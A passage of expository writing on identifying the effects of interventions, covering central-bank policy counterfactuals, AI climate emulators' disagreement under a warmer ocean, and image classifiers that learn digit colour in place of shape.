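A third approach measures how far markets move when the bank announces its decision. But Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson found that forecasts of output growth rose after surprise rate rises, although higher rates should reduce output. Perhaps people concluded that the bank knew the economy was strong. Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson proposed instead that the bank and the forecasters were responding to the same public news, which would make the news a confounder. Suppose a good jobs report signals 0.5% more output and also leads to an unexpected rate rise that lowers output by 0.2%. An economist who overlooks the report will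 see output 0.3% higher after the rise and wrongly conclude that the rise increased it.

### Building a new rule out of old surprises

McKay and Wolf's method needs the effects of both surprise moves today and news shocks, which are announcements today that the bank will later depart from its rule.

In an invented example with two periods, oil becomes more expensive and pushes up inflation now and in the next period, after which the economy returns to normal. The central bank has always raised its interest rate by two points for each extra point of inflation, and is considering three points instead. All the records come from the old rule. From them an economist has measured the following effects, in percentage points relative to normal:

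| | Rate now | Inflation now | Output now | Rate next | Inflation next | Output next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the old rule | 2.5 | 1.25 | −3.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Surprise rate rise now | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise announced for next period | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The announcement reduces inflation immediately because people expect lower inflation and weaker demand in the next period. The old rule then lowers the current rate.

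The economist now looks for a combination of the two policy shocks that makes the new rule hold in both periods after the oil shock. Let *a* be the amount of the surprise and *b* the amount of the announcement, as multiples of those in the table. The rate has to be three times inflation, so

now: 2.5 + 0.8a − b = 3 × (1.25 − 0.4a − 0.5b)

next: 2 + 0.8b = 3 × (1 − 0.4b).

The second equation gives b = 0.5, and the first then gives a = 0.5. Adding half of each policy row to the oil row gives the outcome under the new rule. Inflation is 0.8 and the rate is 2.4 in both periods. Output is 4% below normal now and 2.4% below normal in the next period.

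The numbers come from a small model that the economist did not need to know. In the model, output equals next period's output plus next period's inflation minus the current interest rate. Inflation equals half of output, plus next period's inflation, plus 2 points from oil. Solving these equations directly under the new rule gives the same answer.

An older method, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, uses only the first kind of policy shock. It makes the new rule hold by surprising people in each period.

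| | Rate now | Inflation now | Rate next | Inflation next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| New rule, McKay and Wolf's method | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| New rule, a fresh surprise each period | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The older method overstates current inflation because the people in its calculation still expect the old rule in the next period. When people know that the bank will respond more strongly, inflation falls in advance, so the current interest rate is slightly lower than under the old rule, even though the new rule is tougher.

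The general version works in the same way with more periods. Let x₀ and z₀ be the paths of the outcomes and of the instrument after some event under the old rule. A list of shocks ν, all announced today, changes these paths to x₀ + Θₓν and z₀ + Θ_zν, where the tables Θₓ and Θ_z contain the measured effects of each kind of shock at each date. If the new rule is Ax + Bz = 0, the economist solves

A(x₀ + Θₓν) + B(z₀ + Θ_zν) = 0

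for ν and reads off the paths.

The proof assumes that policy affects people only through the path of the instrument they expect, so it makes no difference to them whether that path comes from a rule or from announced departures from another rule. The calculated paths therefore satisfy both the new rule and the unchanged equations that describe households and firms. If only one outcome satisfies both, the economist has found it. Suitable shocks always exist under these conditions, because the economist can use the difference between what the two rules prescribe along the new path. In the example, this difference is 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.8 points in each period.

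Announcements can also distinguish between Sargent's two theories. Under the old rule in his example, an unexpected point of inflation adds 0.5 to output at once and nothing later, whichever theory is right. But if the bank announces an extra point of inflation for the next quarter, the surprise theory predicts no effect on output in that quarter, while the level theory predicts a rise of 0.5.

### Where the method fails

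The key assumption fails when people use the central bank's actions to infer something they cannot see. McKay and Wolf's main example is a model by Lucas in which people cannot tell what caused the price changes they observe. How strongly they respond depends on how erratic policy usually is, so a new rule changes the effects that the economist measured under the old one. The same problem arises if people treat a rate rise as a sign of what the bank knows about the economy.

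The method also requires the behaviour of households and firms to be linear. Doubling a shock must double its effect, a cut must have the opposite effect of an equal rise, and these effects must be the same size in booms and recessions. McKay and Wolf regard this as a practical restriction, because without it an economist would need far more evidence. The restriction limits the method to rules for responding to ups and downs around a stable long-run position, so the method is poorly suited to a change in the inflation target, such as the move from 2% to 5% in the last section. It can still handle a rule that is itself non-linear, for example because rates cannot fall below zero.

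The main practical obstacle is the shortage of different kinds of shock. Matching every possible path over twenty quarters would take twenty kinds, each with a different effect on the path of rates. McKay and Wolf had only the Romers' shocks, which move rates briefly, and those of Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi, which have a more gradual effect. With fewer shocks than periods, the equations generally have no exact solution, so they chose the combination of shocks that comes closest to satisfying the new rule.

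They tried this on a shock to investment technology that reduces output. Combinations of the two kinds of policy shock came close to reproducing a Taylor-type rule, in which the interest rate responds to inflation and output, and a rule that targets total spending in the economy. No combination reproduced a fixed interest rate, and in the closest one the rate still fell considerably. An economist can measure this failure by comparing the calculated rate with the rate the new rule requires. An overseer could therefore ask an advisor to report this gap before relying on the advisor's forecast.

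### Knowing an effect without knowing the model

The calculation requires much less than a full model of the economy. Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, compare it to predicting a price from supply and demand. If growers supply 10 more tonnes for each extra pound, and buyers end up taking 20 tonnes more, the price rises by £2. Finding this increase requires the slope of supply, but not the slope of demand or the reason buyers wanted more. Similarly, a model can be wrong about what causes recessions and still give the right answer about a new rule, if it forecasts well and estimates the effects of policy correctly.

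*Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (Wang, 2026) proves a related result for changes to the path of interest rates over a limited period. If two linear models have the same responses to the relevant shocks, and policy affects people only through the expected path, the models must predict the same effects from the change. Advisors who disagree about how households decide what to spend would therefore predict the same effects, provided that they accepted the same measured responses.

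Their disagreement can still matter for policies that are unlike past surprises. Caravello and colleagues find that most of the available evidence concerns short-lived rate changes. They fitted several models to this evidence, including one with a single typical household, one with households that differ in income and wealth, and a third type in which firms pay less attention to the distant future when they set prices. All of the models could match the evidence.

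The first two models also agreed about the effects of changes in rates far ahead, but the third, in which firms are less attentive, predicted much weaker effects on current inflation. The disagreement made little difference when Caravello and colleagues asked whether policy could have steadied the post-war American economy, because the answer depended mainly on near-term rates. It mattered a great deal for the inflation that began in 2021. In the first two models, the Federal Reserve could have reduced inflation by promising higher rates later, with little or no loss of output in the short run, but in the third this promise did not work.

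For an overseer faced with these models, the useful evidence would be the effect of a credible promise about distant interest rates. The overseer doesn't need to find out which model is true in every respect. Until someone measures that effect, more data on short-lived surprises won't resolve the dispute.

### Departures too small to change expectations

Sims and Zha's method gives the wrong answer in the oil example because people would come to expect the new rule. If the departure from the old rule were small and temporary, they might reasonably go on expecting the old one. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, investigated how far a central bank can depart from its rule before people change their expectations.

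In Leeper and Zha's simulated economy, the money supply grows by about 3% a year in one regime and 13% in another. People see money growth but not the regime, which they infer using Bayes' rule. They start out 98% sure that they are in the low-growth regime. Leeper and Zha compared the direct effect of extra money, which holds beliefs about the regime fixed, with the additional effect of changes in those beliefs. They call a policy modest if its direct effect is well within two standard deviations of the usual variation in such effects. The table gives the effects on output after four years, in those standard deviations.

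| Extra money growth | Direct effect | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| ⅔ of a typical monthly shock, for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| ⅓ of a typical monthly shock, for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 8 typical shocks a month, for 4 months | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| ⅔ for 48 months, with more similar regimes | 3.32 | −0.06 |

The policies in the first and third rows add the same total, 32 typical monthly shocks. The large, brief one quickly convinces people that the regime has changed, but they return to their old belief once it ends. The small, persistent one reduces their confidence in the low-growth regime to 4%, and this change in beliefs cancels the whole gain in output. In Leeper and Zha's equations, once money growth has settled at its higher rate, each month provides about 0.2 nats of evidence for the high-growth regime, enough to overturn initial odds of 49 to 1 against it in about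 a year and a half.

In the last row, the regimes have money growth of 6.4% and 9.4%, closer to American experience. The modesty test gives a false alarm there because the direct effect is large but people's beliefs barely change. Leeper and Zha acknowledge that the test can also miss a problem, particularly if people were initially unsure about the regime. Using American data from 1959 to 1998, they found that many options the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest but can still change the outlook enough to matter.

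An overseer can use the test to limit what it accepts from an advisor whose model ignores changes in expectations. The advisor's forecasts might be acceptable for a quarter-point departure lasting six months but not for a permanent change of strategy. Harrison (2014) recommends the same test for simulations of forward guidance, a central bank's announcements about its future rates. Wang adds that surprises are least credible when they are large, persistent and all in the same direction, because people would take them as a sign of a new regime.

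### Choosing a policy from uncertain estimates

Even when economists can identify the effects of policy, they have to estimate them from limited data. They usually put the estimates into the formula for the best policy as though they were exact. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) shows that this plug-in rule can do more harm than leaving policy unchanged.

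Suppose inflation is heading for one point above target. A one-point rate rise would actually lower it by 0.5 points, but the estimate is 0.1, with a standard error of 0.3. The plug-in rule divides the estimate by its square, which gives a ten-point rise and would push inflation four points below target. A more cautious rule adds the square of the standard error to the denominator, which gives 0.1/(0.01 + 0.09) = 1. The bank then raises the rate by one point, leaving inflation half a point above target. When the estimate is precise, the two rules give nearly the same answer.

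Montiel Olea and colleagues also considered a policymaker who wants the best guarantee against the worst case. If that policymaker has more than one target, such as inflation and unemployment, the best choice is to ignore the estimates and do nothing, because the true effects might be so badly aligned with the targets that any response to noisy data would only add error. They still recommend the cautious rule, because it does much better than inaction when the evidence is good. With one policy instrument and several targets, its worst-case expected loss is at most 10.4% above that of doing nothing. They also advise policymakers to prefer an imprecise estimate with little bias to a precise one with more bias, since the cautious rule allows for known imprecision but not for hidden bias.

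Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, reached a similar view of the plug-in rule using a different method. They drew many possible sets of true effects consistent with American data and simulated the decisions each rule would produce. A Bayesian rule, which averages over the uncertainty in the estimates, had a lower expected loss than the plug-in rule for at least 95% of the sets.

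They then asked what the Federal Reserve should have done at the start of 2006, using only data available by the end of 2005. The best path depended on whether the Fed announced it in advance. If the Fed acted through repeated surprises, both rules recommended rates well above the actual ones. But the surprises would have had to be large for several quarters in a row, and people would probably have come to expect them. If the Fed announced its path, the Bayesian rule recommended a moderate tightening followed by easing, while the plug-in rule's advice changed shape and sign.

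### Responses that never appear in the data

Some claims about a policy rule concern events that the rule is supposed to prevent. For example, many economists credited a change in the Federal Reserve's response to expected inflation with ending the high inflation of the 1970s. In 2000, Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated that before 1979 the Fed had raised its interest rate by 0.83 points for each one-point rise in expected inflation, and afterwards by 2.15 points. Economists thought this change mattered because, in standard models, a response above 1 rules out self-fulfilling bursts of inflation.

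Cochrane (2011), in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*, argued that if those models are right, regressions cannot measure the response. The simplest version has two equations:

rate = r + expected inflation in the next period

rate = r + φ × inflation + x.

The first comes from savers, who want a constant real return r. The second is the bank's rule, where φ is its response to inflation and x is a disturbance, of which a share ρ carries over into the next period. Together they imply that expected inflation in the next period is φ × inflation + x. If φ is above 1, nearly every starting value for inflation leads to expected inflation that grows without limit. The models assume that the economy avoids such paths, which leaves only

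inflation = −x/(φ − ρ).

On that path, expected inflation in the next period is ρ × inflation, so

rate = r + ρ × inflation.

A regression of the rate on inflation therefore gives ρ, the persistence of the disturbance, regardless of φ. If ρ is 0.5, a bank with φ = 1.5 will produce the same record as a bank with φ = 2.5 whose disturbances are twice as large, and the regression will give 0.5 for both.

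In these models, φ matters because of what the bank would do if inflation left its equilibrium path, the one people expect. Inflation never leaves that path, so the response never occurs. A change of regime could separate Sargent's two theories, but it doesn't help here because the response is missing from the data both before and after the change. As Vansteenberghe notes, no series from an economy in equilibrium could refute a claim about the response. Cochrane also disputes the assumption that economies avoid explosive inflation, pointing out that hyperinflations have happened.

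Several economists have replied by changing the model. Carlos Carvalho, Fernanda Nechio and Tiago Tristão argue that the error in such regressions is small because policy disturbances cause little of the variation in inflation. For example, if x is removed and the real return that savers want varies while the r in the bank's rule stays fixed, the bank responds only to inflation and the regression gives φ. Cochrane answers such arguments by saying that, under the theory, banks should respond directly to changes in the return savers want, and those responses then become part of the disturbance. Carvalho, Nechio and Tristão also concede that the direction of the error depends on φ being above 1, so their result cannot show that φ is above 1.

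Others have shown that φ becomes measurable under a different form of policy rule, or if inflation or spending habits adjust slowly, or if one restricts the kind of disturbance the bank can cause. Vansteenberghe judges that these replies accept Cochrane's logic and avoid his conclusion by adding assumptions. That seems fair, but the replies still have value because some of the assumptions may be true. An overseer would need evidence for them from outside the regression.

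McKay and Wolf's method never uses the old rule, so it doesn't require knowing φ. It finds one outcome consistent with the new rule but cannot show that it is the only one. Two advisors could agree on how the economy would respond to an oil shock under the new rule and still disagree about whether the rule would prevent a self-fulfilling burst of inflation.

Surveys of professional forecasters offer some indirect evidence. Bauer, Carolin Pflueger and Adi Sunderam compared forecasters' expectations for the economy with their expectations for interest rates to estimate the rule that forecasters think the Federal Reserve follows. Their data include expectations about conditions that never arose, which records of actual rates can't cover. But forecasters may be mistaken about the rule, and they mostly describe futures they consider plausible, which would not include an inflation that the central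 bank is certain to prevent.

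## AI climate models: similar on the past, divided about a warmer ocean

Central banks surprise people often enough for economists to learn from the results, but climate scientists have only one Earth and can't warm its oceans by four degrees to see what happens to the land. They have mostly relied on physics-based models, which use equations to calculate the movement of air, heat and moisture, and approximations for clouds and other small-scale processes. Researchers have now trained neural networks on past weather to simulate the atmosphere. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports that these AI models run about 100 times faster than physics-based ones. Anyone can change one of their inputs and see what they predict, so people can use them for advice about interventions as well as to simulate the past.

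### Eight models trained on one record

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports the first round of the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP), to which six groups submitted eight models. The groups trained the models on the years 1979–2014 of ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a weather model, and kept 2015–2024 for testing. One model, DLESyM, had already been trained on data up to mid-2016, which made its test slightly easier.

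Each group ran its model five times from late 1978 to the end of 2024. The only inputs that changed during a run were the seasonal cycle of sunlight, sea surface temperature and sea ice. The models computed everything else, including temperatures over land. The groups then intervened on the sea's temperature by repeating the runs with the surface 2 °C and 4 °C warmer everywhere.

Henn and colleagues used GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model from an American government laboratory, for comparison. Most of the AI models had lower average errors than CM4 on the historical record. The comparison favoured the AI models somewhat, because they were trained on ERA5 and nobody had tuned CM4 to it directly. CM4's run ended in 2014, so it could not be included in the comparison for the test decade.

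The models' predictions for a warmer sea differed much more. In CM4's 4 °C run, air over the ocean warmed by about as much as the water, and air over land warmed by more. NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM came fairly close to this result. The two ArchesWeather models predicted general warming but left out the extra warming over land. The other three, ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5, predicted too little warming over the ocean and cooling over land, which Henn and colleagues call implausible. (The eighth model, NeuralGCM, is a coarser version of NeuralGCM-HRD.)

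### Warning signs in the record

The models had also disagreed in some ways about the past. A model can have a low average error, meaning its typical climate is close to the real one, and still get the rate of warming wrong.

| Model | Warming on the record | Land when the sea is warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | close to ERA5 throughout | warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM | close globally, somewhat weak over land | warms more than the sea |
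| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | close globally, with sudden jumps over land | warms, but without the extra |
| cBottle-1.3 | close until 2014, then too cold | cools |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | too weak throughout | cools |
| MD-1.5 | too weak throughout | cools |

The three models that predicted cooling over land also underestimated the warming in 2015–2024 the most. An overseer who ranked the models by average error could easily have missed this, but checking their trends would have given good reason to distrust all three.

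*Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the land warmed between 1981 and 2014. The warming was 0.96 °C in ERA5. The middle 90% of the AIMIP runs ranged from −0.28 to 1.18 °C, compared with 0.63 to 1.06 °C for physics-based models. MD-1.5, which cooled slightly, accounts for the negative end. Without it, the range is 0.26 to 1.24 °C, which is still wider than that of the physics-based models.

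A model can also match an observed trend for the wrong reasons. In the ArchesWeather models' runs, land temperature jumps abruptly at some point between 1981 and 1994, in a year that varies from run to run. No such jump happened in reality. When Baxter and colleagues allowed for the jumps, the ratio of land warming to ocean warming fell by 34% in ArchesWeather and 19% in ArchesWeatherGen. The models therefore matched the extra warming over land partly by accident, and that extra warming was missing when the groups ran them with a warmer ocean.

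AI models' agreement on past data is also a poor guide to how much they will disagree about an intervention. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026) compared five of the AIMIP models with five physics-based ones, leaving out cBottle and MD-1.5. They subtracted each model's long-run average, then measured the variance between the models' monthly land temperatures. On the historical record, it was 0.73 squared degrees for the AI models and 2.18 for the physics-based ones. For the AI models, it was 0.69 in the test decade, so the new years gave no sign of greater disagreement. It rose to 1.42 when the sea was 2 °C warmer, with an interval of 0.78 to 1.70 that partly reflects which models are included.

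The AI models probably agreed so closely because they were all trained on the same data. Someone who used the spread between them to measure uncertainty would have been too confident that the past applied to a warmer ocean.

### Carbon dioxide and the sea warmed together

ACE2-ERA5, an earlier relative of ACE2.1-ERA5 from the Allen Institute for AI, shows that a model can match the warming trend and still be a poor guide to interventions. It takes both sea temperature and carbon dioxide as inputs. In *ACE2*, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) used it to simulate 1940 to 2020 and found that it followed global temperature closely, with an R² of 0.93 (1 is a perfect match). It did about as well in a decade left out of its training. But they also warned that its responses to separate changes in sea temperature and carbon dioxide were "not entirely realistic".

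Baxter and colleagues ran ACE2-ERA5 37 times with the observed rise in carbon dioxide and 37 times with carbon dioxide held at its average for the training years. Both sets used the recorded sea temperatures. With carbon dioxide fixed, neither the land nor the upper air over the tropics warmed.

Physics-based models produce very different results. Their average land warming was 0.90 °C with all the observed influences and 0.60 °C when modellers kept carbon dioxide, aerosols and other outside influences at pre-industrial levels, so two-thirds of the warming came through the ocean. The two experiments don't match exactly, but the physics-based models still produced most of their land warming even though more of their inputs were removed.

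A redesigned version of the model has the same problem. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level while the sea warmed as it really had. The model's global warming trend for 1980–2019 fell to about half of ERA5's. They conclude that the model uses carbon dioxide as a shortcut for predicting warming, and describe this as a known result of training on ERA5 alone.

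This is a failure of identification. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature rose together during the training years, so the record says little about how much of the land's warming to credit to each. A simple invented model shows the consequences. Suppose that

land warming = a × sea warming + b × rise in carbon dioxide.

Suppose also that the sea warmed by 0.4 °C and the land by 0.9 °C while carbon dioxide rose by an amount we'll call one unit, and that sea temperature and carbon dioxide always rose in proportion. Then any a and b for which 0.4a + b = 0.9 will match the record perfectly.

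| a | b | Land warming on the record | The same years with carbon dioxide fixed | Sea 4 °C warmer, carbon dioxide unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +6 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 2.25 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +9 |

The first row resembles the physics-based models and the second resembles ACE2-ERA5. In the third row, a warmer sea cools the land. All four rows are observationally equivalent, like the advisors' accounts of the drug.

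The four rows would also give the same prediction if sea temperature and carbon dioxide kept rising in the same proportion. If the sea warmed by 4 °C and carbon dioxide rose by ten units, each would give 9 °C of land warming. The mistake matters when the two stop rising in proportion, for instance if carbon dioxide rises quickly and the ocean takes years to catch up. Clark and colleagues describe an earlier AI model trained on climates in which the ocean had already adjusted to the carbon dioxide level. When researchers suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the simulated lower atmosphere reached its final, much hotter state in about 90 days, while the ocean was still cool.

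Real records contain more information than the invented ones. During an El Niño, the tropical Pacific warms for about a year while carbon dioxide keeps rising steadily. ACE2 reproduces the effects on rainfall well, but a short warming in one region doesn't show what would happen if the whole ocean stayed warmer.

### Leaving carbon dioxide out

The organisers of AIMIP banned carbon dioxide as an input because of this danger. They worried that its steady rise could let a model learn the dates of particular events, such as large El Niños, instead of their causes. Without carbon dioxide, ACE2.1-ERA5 failed to reproduce the warming that its predecessor had matched with it, and Henn and colleagues think the missing input is the likely reason.

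A model without carbon dioxide as an input can make the opposite mistake and attribute carbon dioxide's direct effects to the sea. In the last row of the table, the model attributes all 0.9 °C to sea temperature, which overstates the effect of a warmer sea by half. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. A likely example is the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, which has cooled mainly because of carbon dioxide and changes in ozone. Baxter and colleagues found that most of the AIMIP models reproduced this cooling, although they had neither carbon dioxide nor ozone as an input.

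The three AIMIP models that cooled the land had no carbon dioxide input, so confusion between two inputs cannot have directly caused the cooling. Their difficulty was that the record contains no ocean as warm as the one in the experiment. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, note that sea temperatures in most regions rarely vary by more than 2 °C from year to year. A network can fit everything within that range and behave in almost any way beyond it. Signs of this problem already appear in the present climate. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) found that when recent conditions fall outside the bulk of their training data, AI weather and climate models give temperatures that are too low, closer to those of the past.

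### A wind cycle that one model had memorised

The quasi-biennial oscillation is a cycle of a little over two years in which the wind high above the equator switches between easterly and westerly. The atmosphere generates this cycle itself, so sea temperatures do not set its timing. Baxter and colleagues found that cBottle still matched it from 1980 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.98 in every run, but that the correlation was −0.1 from 2015 to 2024.

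The collapse occurred because cBottle produces each snapshot of the atmosphere separately, from the date and that month's sea temperatures, so it can't continue a cycle from the previous snapshot. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it had learned which winds went with which pattern of sea temperatures in the training years. Those associations didn't cover the new patterns.

Held-out data were useful here, unlike in the dispute over the Phillips curve, where both theories would have passed. They exposed memorisation, because a memorised answer does not help in a new year. But they did not reveal ACE2-ERA5's error in separating the effects of carbon dioxide and sea temperature, because the two were still rising together in its held-out decade.

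The failure was also specific to the wind. After removing the trend, Baxter and colleagues found that cBottle's land temperatures correlated slightly better with ERA5 in the test years (0.87) than in the training years (0.78), even though they were 0.85 °C too cold on average. Sea temperatures largely determine land temperatures from year to year, so the model had a real relationship to learn.

### Whether every model received the same intervention

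The models also differ in how they take in sea temperatures. A neural network that covers the whole globe may need a number at every point, including on land, where there is no sea temperature. The groups filled these gaps in different ways, and Henn and colleagues suggest that this may account for some of the disagreement.

The cBottle group set every land point to a constant 290 K (about 17 °C) and kept that value when they warmed the ocean. The ArchesWeather models and MD-1.5 also used fixed land values. The inputs to all these models therefore combined a hotter ocean with unchanged land, which could have resembled an unfamiliar pattern instead of a warmer world. DLESyM's group filled in the land values by interpolating between the surrounding seas, and added the extra 2 or 4 °C there too. This might partly explain DLESyM's good result.

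So "warming the sea by 4 °C" was not quite the same action for every model, much as "taking hormones" covered both starting and continuing. But the way the models filled in values over land cannot explain the whole split. The ArchesWeather models and cBottle all used fixed values, yet the ArchesWeather models predicted warmer land and cBottle predicted cooler land. ACE2.1-ERA5 and NeuralGCM also made opposite predictions, although both merged sea temperatures with separate information about the land. Henn and colleagues conclude that other features, such as the networks' design, must also matter. Retraining one model with several ways of filling in the land values would show how much this choice contributes.

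### What physical laws can rule out

Nobody can run the experiment on the real ocean, so researchers judge the predictions in other ways, such as checking them against physical laws or building those laws into the model. A model that creates energy from nothing must be wrong somewhere, but obeying a few laws is much weaker evidence that a model's predictions are right. ACE2, for example, conserves the atmosphere's dry air and moisture exactly, and still predicts that land cools when the sea warms.

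Clark and colleagues tested whether making their model conserve energy would help. It made no consistent difference to their results for a sea 4 °C warmer. It improved the model's response to a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, but the response was still inaccurate. A model can conserve total energy and still put the heat in the wrong place.

NeuralGCM has more physics built in. It calculates large-scale air movements from equations and uses a neural network only for what the equations leave out. This may be why it handled the warmer ocean well. Chen and colleagues compared it with seven physics-based models under 4 °C of warming and found similar global changes in temperature and rainfall. But its upper atmosphere responded differently, and an earlier version did well at 1 and 2 °C but departed from the physics-based results at 4 °C.

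An overseer looking only at the observed record might not have preferred NeuralGCM. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) found that ACE2-ERA5, which lacks NeuralGCM's built-in physics equations, did better on several recorded trends, including how warming varies with height outside the tropics. The equations gave NeuralGCM an advantage mainly when the sea was warmer than any in the data.

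### How far to trust the physics-based models

Calling a prediction implausible because CM4 disagrees with it assumes that CM4 is roughly right. One good reason to give physics-based models more weight in a warmer world is that the laws of motion and heat will not change with the temperature of the sea. These models have also made correct predictions in advance. Rucker and colleagues point out that the models predicted the Arctic's unusually fast warming decades before anyone observed it.

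Physics-based models have well-known errors too. They simulate the upper air over the tropics warming almost twice as fast as it has, and they miss the drying of arid regions such as the American Southwest. They also underestimate the quantity in dispute, the ratio of land warming to sea warming. *A Land-Sea Contrast Pattern in Surface Temperature and Atmospheric Circulation Trends* (2026) reports that none of the current generation of these models reproduces the observed ratio.

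That error makes the three predictions of cooling look worse, because it suggests that the land would warm even more than CM4 predicts. It also means that a small difference from CM4 is weak evidence against an AI model. The physics-based models are reliable enough to rule out cooling over land, but not to determine whether the land would warm by 5 or 6 °C.

### Checking whether the parts fit together

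Baxter and colleagues propose judging AI models by physical consistency, meaning whether a model's temperatures, humidity and winds respond together to its inputs as theory and experiments with physics-based models suggest they should. This can reveal when a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason, even if every individual trend looks good.

For example, the southern hemisphere's summer jet stream has moved towards the pole. In theory, a growing temperature contrast between the subtropics and the Antarctic, high in the atmosphere, drives this shift. ArchesWeatherGen and ACE2.1-ERA5 both reproduced the observed shift without the growing contrast, so there is less reason to expect their winds to be right in a different climate.

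The check requires knowing the right relation, and the data can be wrong. ERA5 shows the lower tropical air becoming drier before the early 1990s, but neither the AI models nor the physics-based ones reproduce this. Other reconstructions differ from ERA5 on this point, and the drying may come from an error in how ERA5 combines observations, so a model that doesn't show it might be correct. Passing the check is also limited evidence, because a model could learn relations that hold in the present climate but fail to reproduce them in a hotter one.

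### Switching off one input

Holding carbon dioxide fixed tests how the model uses that input, which no amount of past data can show. An overseer can easily set carbon dioxide in a model, but not in the atmosphere. The result describes only the model, so judging it still requires an independent idea of the right response. The physics-based models provide one for land temperature.

Models sometimes pass this test. When McGibbon and colleagues fixed carbon dioxide in ACE2.5-ERA5, the cooling of the stratosphere disappeared, as it should. ACE2-ERA5 also correctly split a change in summer winds over Europe between its causes. On one measure, fixing carbon dioxide left 31% of the trend, the same share as physics-based models keep without their outside influences, though the trend itself was much too weak in both ACE2-ERA5 and the physics-based models. A model can evidently use an input sensibly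 for one variable and badly for another, so an overseer has to test the variable that matters.

A small intervention may miss problems that a larger one would reveal. Clark and colleagues trained one model that gave reasonable surface temperatures when they held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level but was inaccurate when they warmed the sea by 4 °C. Researchers can also warm one patch of ocean at a time. Wu, Rebassoo and colleagues did this with an AI copy of a physics-based model in *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* (2025). They found that the copy and the original responded similarly overall but differed in the geographical details.

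### Running the missing experiment inside a simulator

Clark and colleagues went further and created training data in which carbon dioxide and sea temperature did not move together. They used SHiELD, a physics-based model in which they could set both. In nine simulations, each five years long, the sea warmed by 1 °C a year. Every 30 days they set carbon dioxide to a random level between a quarter of and four times a central level, which was one, two or four times the 1997 concentration. The random draws broke the link between the two causes, as the coin did in the drug trial.

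They then trained AI models to imitate SHiELD. Some learned only from ordinary simulations and others from a mix of ordinary and random ones, but each had 90 years of data in total. An older version, trained only on simulations of the historical period, had predicted cooler land when the sea was 4 °C warmer. The new model that learned from the random simulations matched SHiELD's response with a typical error of 0.22 °C. That model was built to conserve energy, but a version trained on the same data without that constraint still approximately conserved it.

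The same kind of network could therefore learn the separate effects once the data contained them. Clark and colleagues could confirm the improvement by running SHiELD itself with a warmer sea and comparing the results. Nobody can collect such data from the real atmosphere, and a model trained on SHiELD's output also learns SHiELD's mistakes. If SHiELD warms the land too little for a given warming of the sea, the model will too.

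## Image classifiers: choosing the interventions that separate rival models

Climate researchers could vary carbon dioxide and sea temperature separately only in a simulator, which may not match the real atmosphere. An image classifier is a neural network that labels pictures, and researchers who want to know how one works can experiment on it directly. They can change one feature of a picture, run the network again and see the true result. They can also run every experiment of interest, and so check whether a method for choosing a few of them gave the right answer.

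Khanzadeh and colleagues built such a test from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each picture shows three digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. A small pointer selects the left digit, and a large pointer selects the right. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is large and 0 if it is small. For example, a pointer of 7 with a 9 on the right gives the label 1.

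The digits are also coloured, with a hue between 0 (green) and 1 (red). In the observed pictures, large digits always have a hue of at least 0.75 and small digits a hue of at most 0.25. A network can therefore label every one of these pictures correctly by recognising shapes, or by ignoring shapes and treating reddish digits as large. Size and hue are correlated here, as the drug and fitness were in the hospital's records.

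Khanzadeh and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on up to 60,000 of these pictures, and the networks made no errors on held-out pictures. They then edited one digit at a time, changing its hue or swapping it for a digit of the other size. On 26% of the edited pictures, the networks disagreed with the labels that the shapes implied. A rule that uses only hue would disagree on almost exactly the same share, so the networks had learned the hue rule.

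The results changed when the training pictures included some digits with a random hue.

| Digits with a random hue | Training pictures | Error on held-out pictures | Error on edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.0% | 26.4% |
| None | 60,000 | 0.0% | 26.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 26.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 60,000 | 0.1% | 13.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 1.4% | 22.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 60,000 | 0.4% | 3.2% |

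If one digit in ten has a random hue, the data include small red digits and large green ones, and a network trained on enough of them learns to use shape. Without such digits, sixty times as much data made no difference. In the middle case, the extra data halved the error on edited pictures, but the held-out error stayed at 0.1% and so didn't show the improvement.

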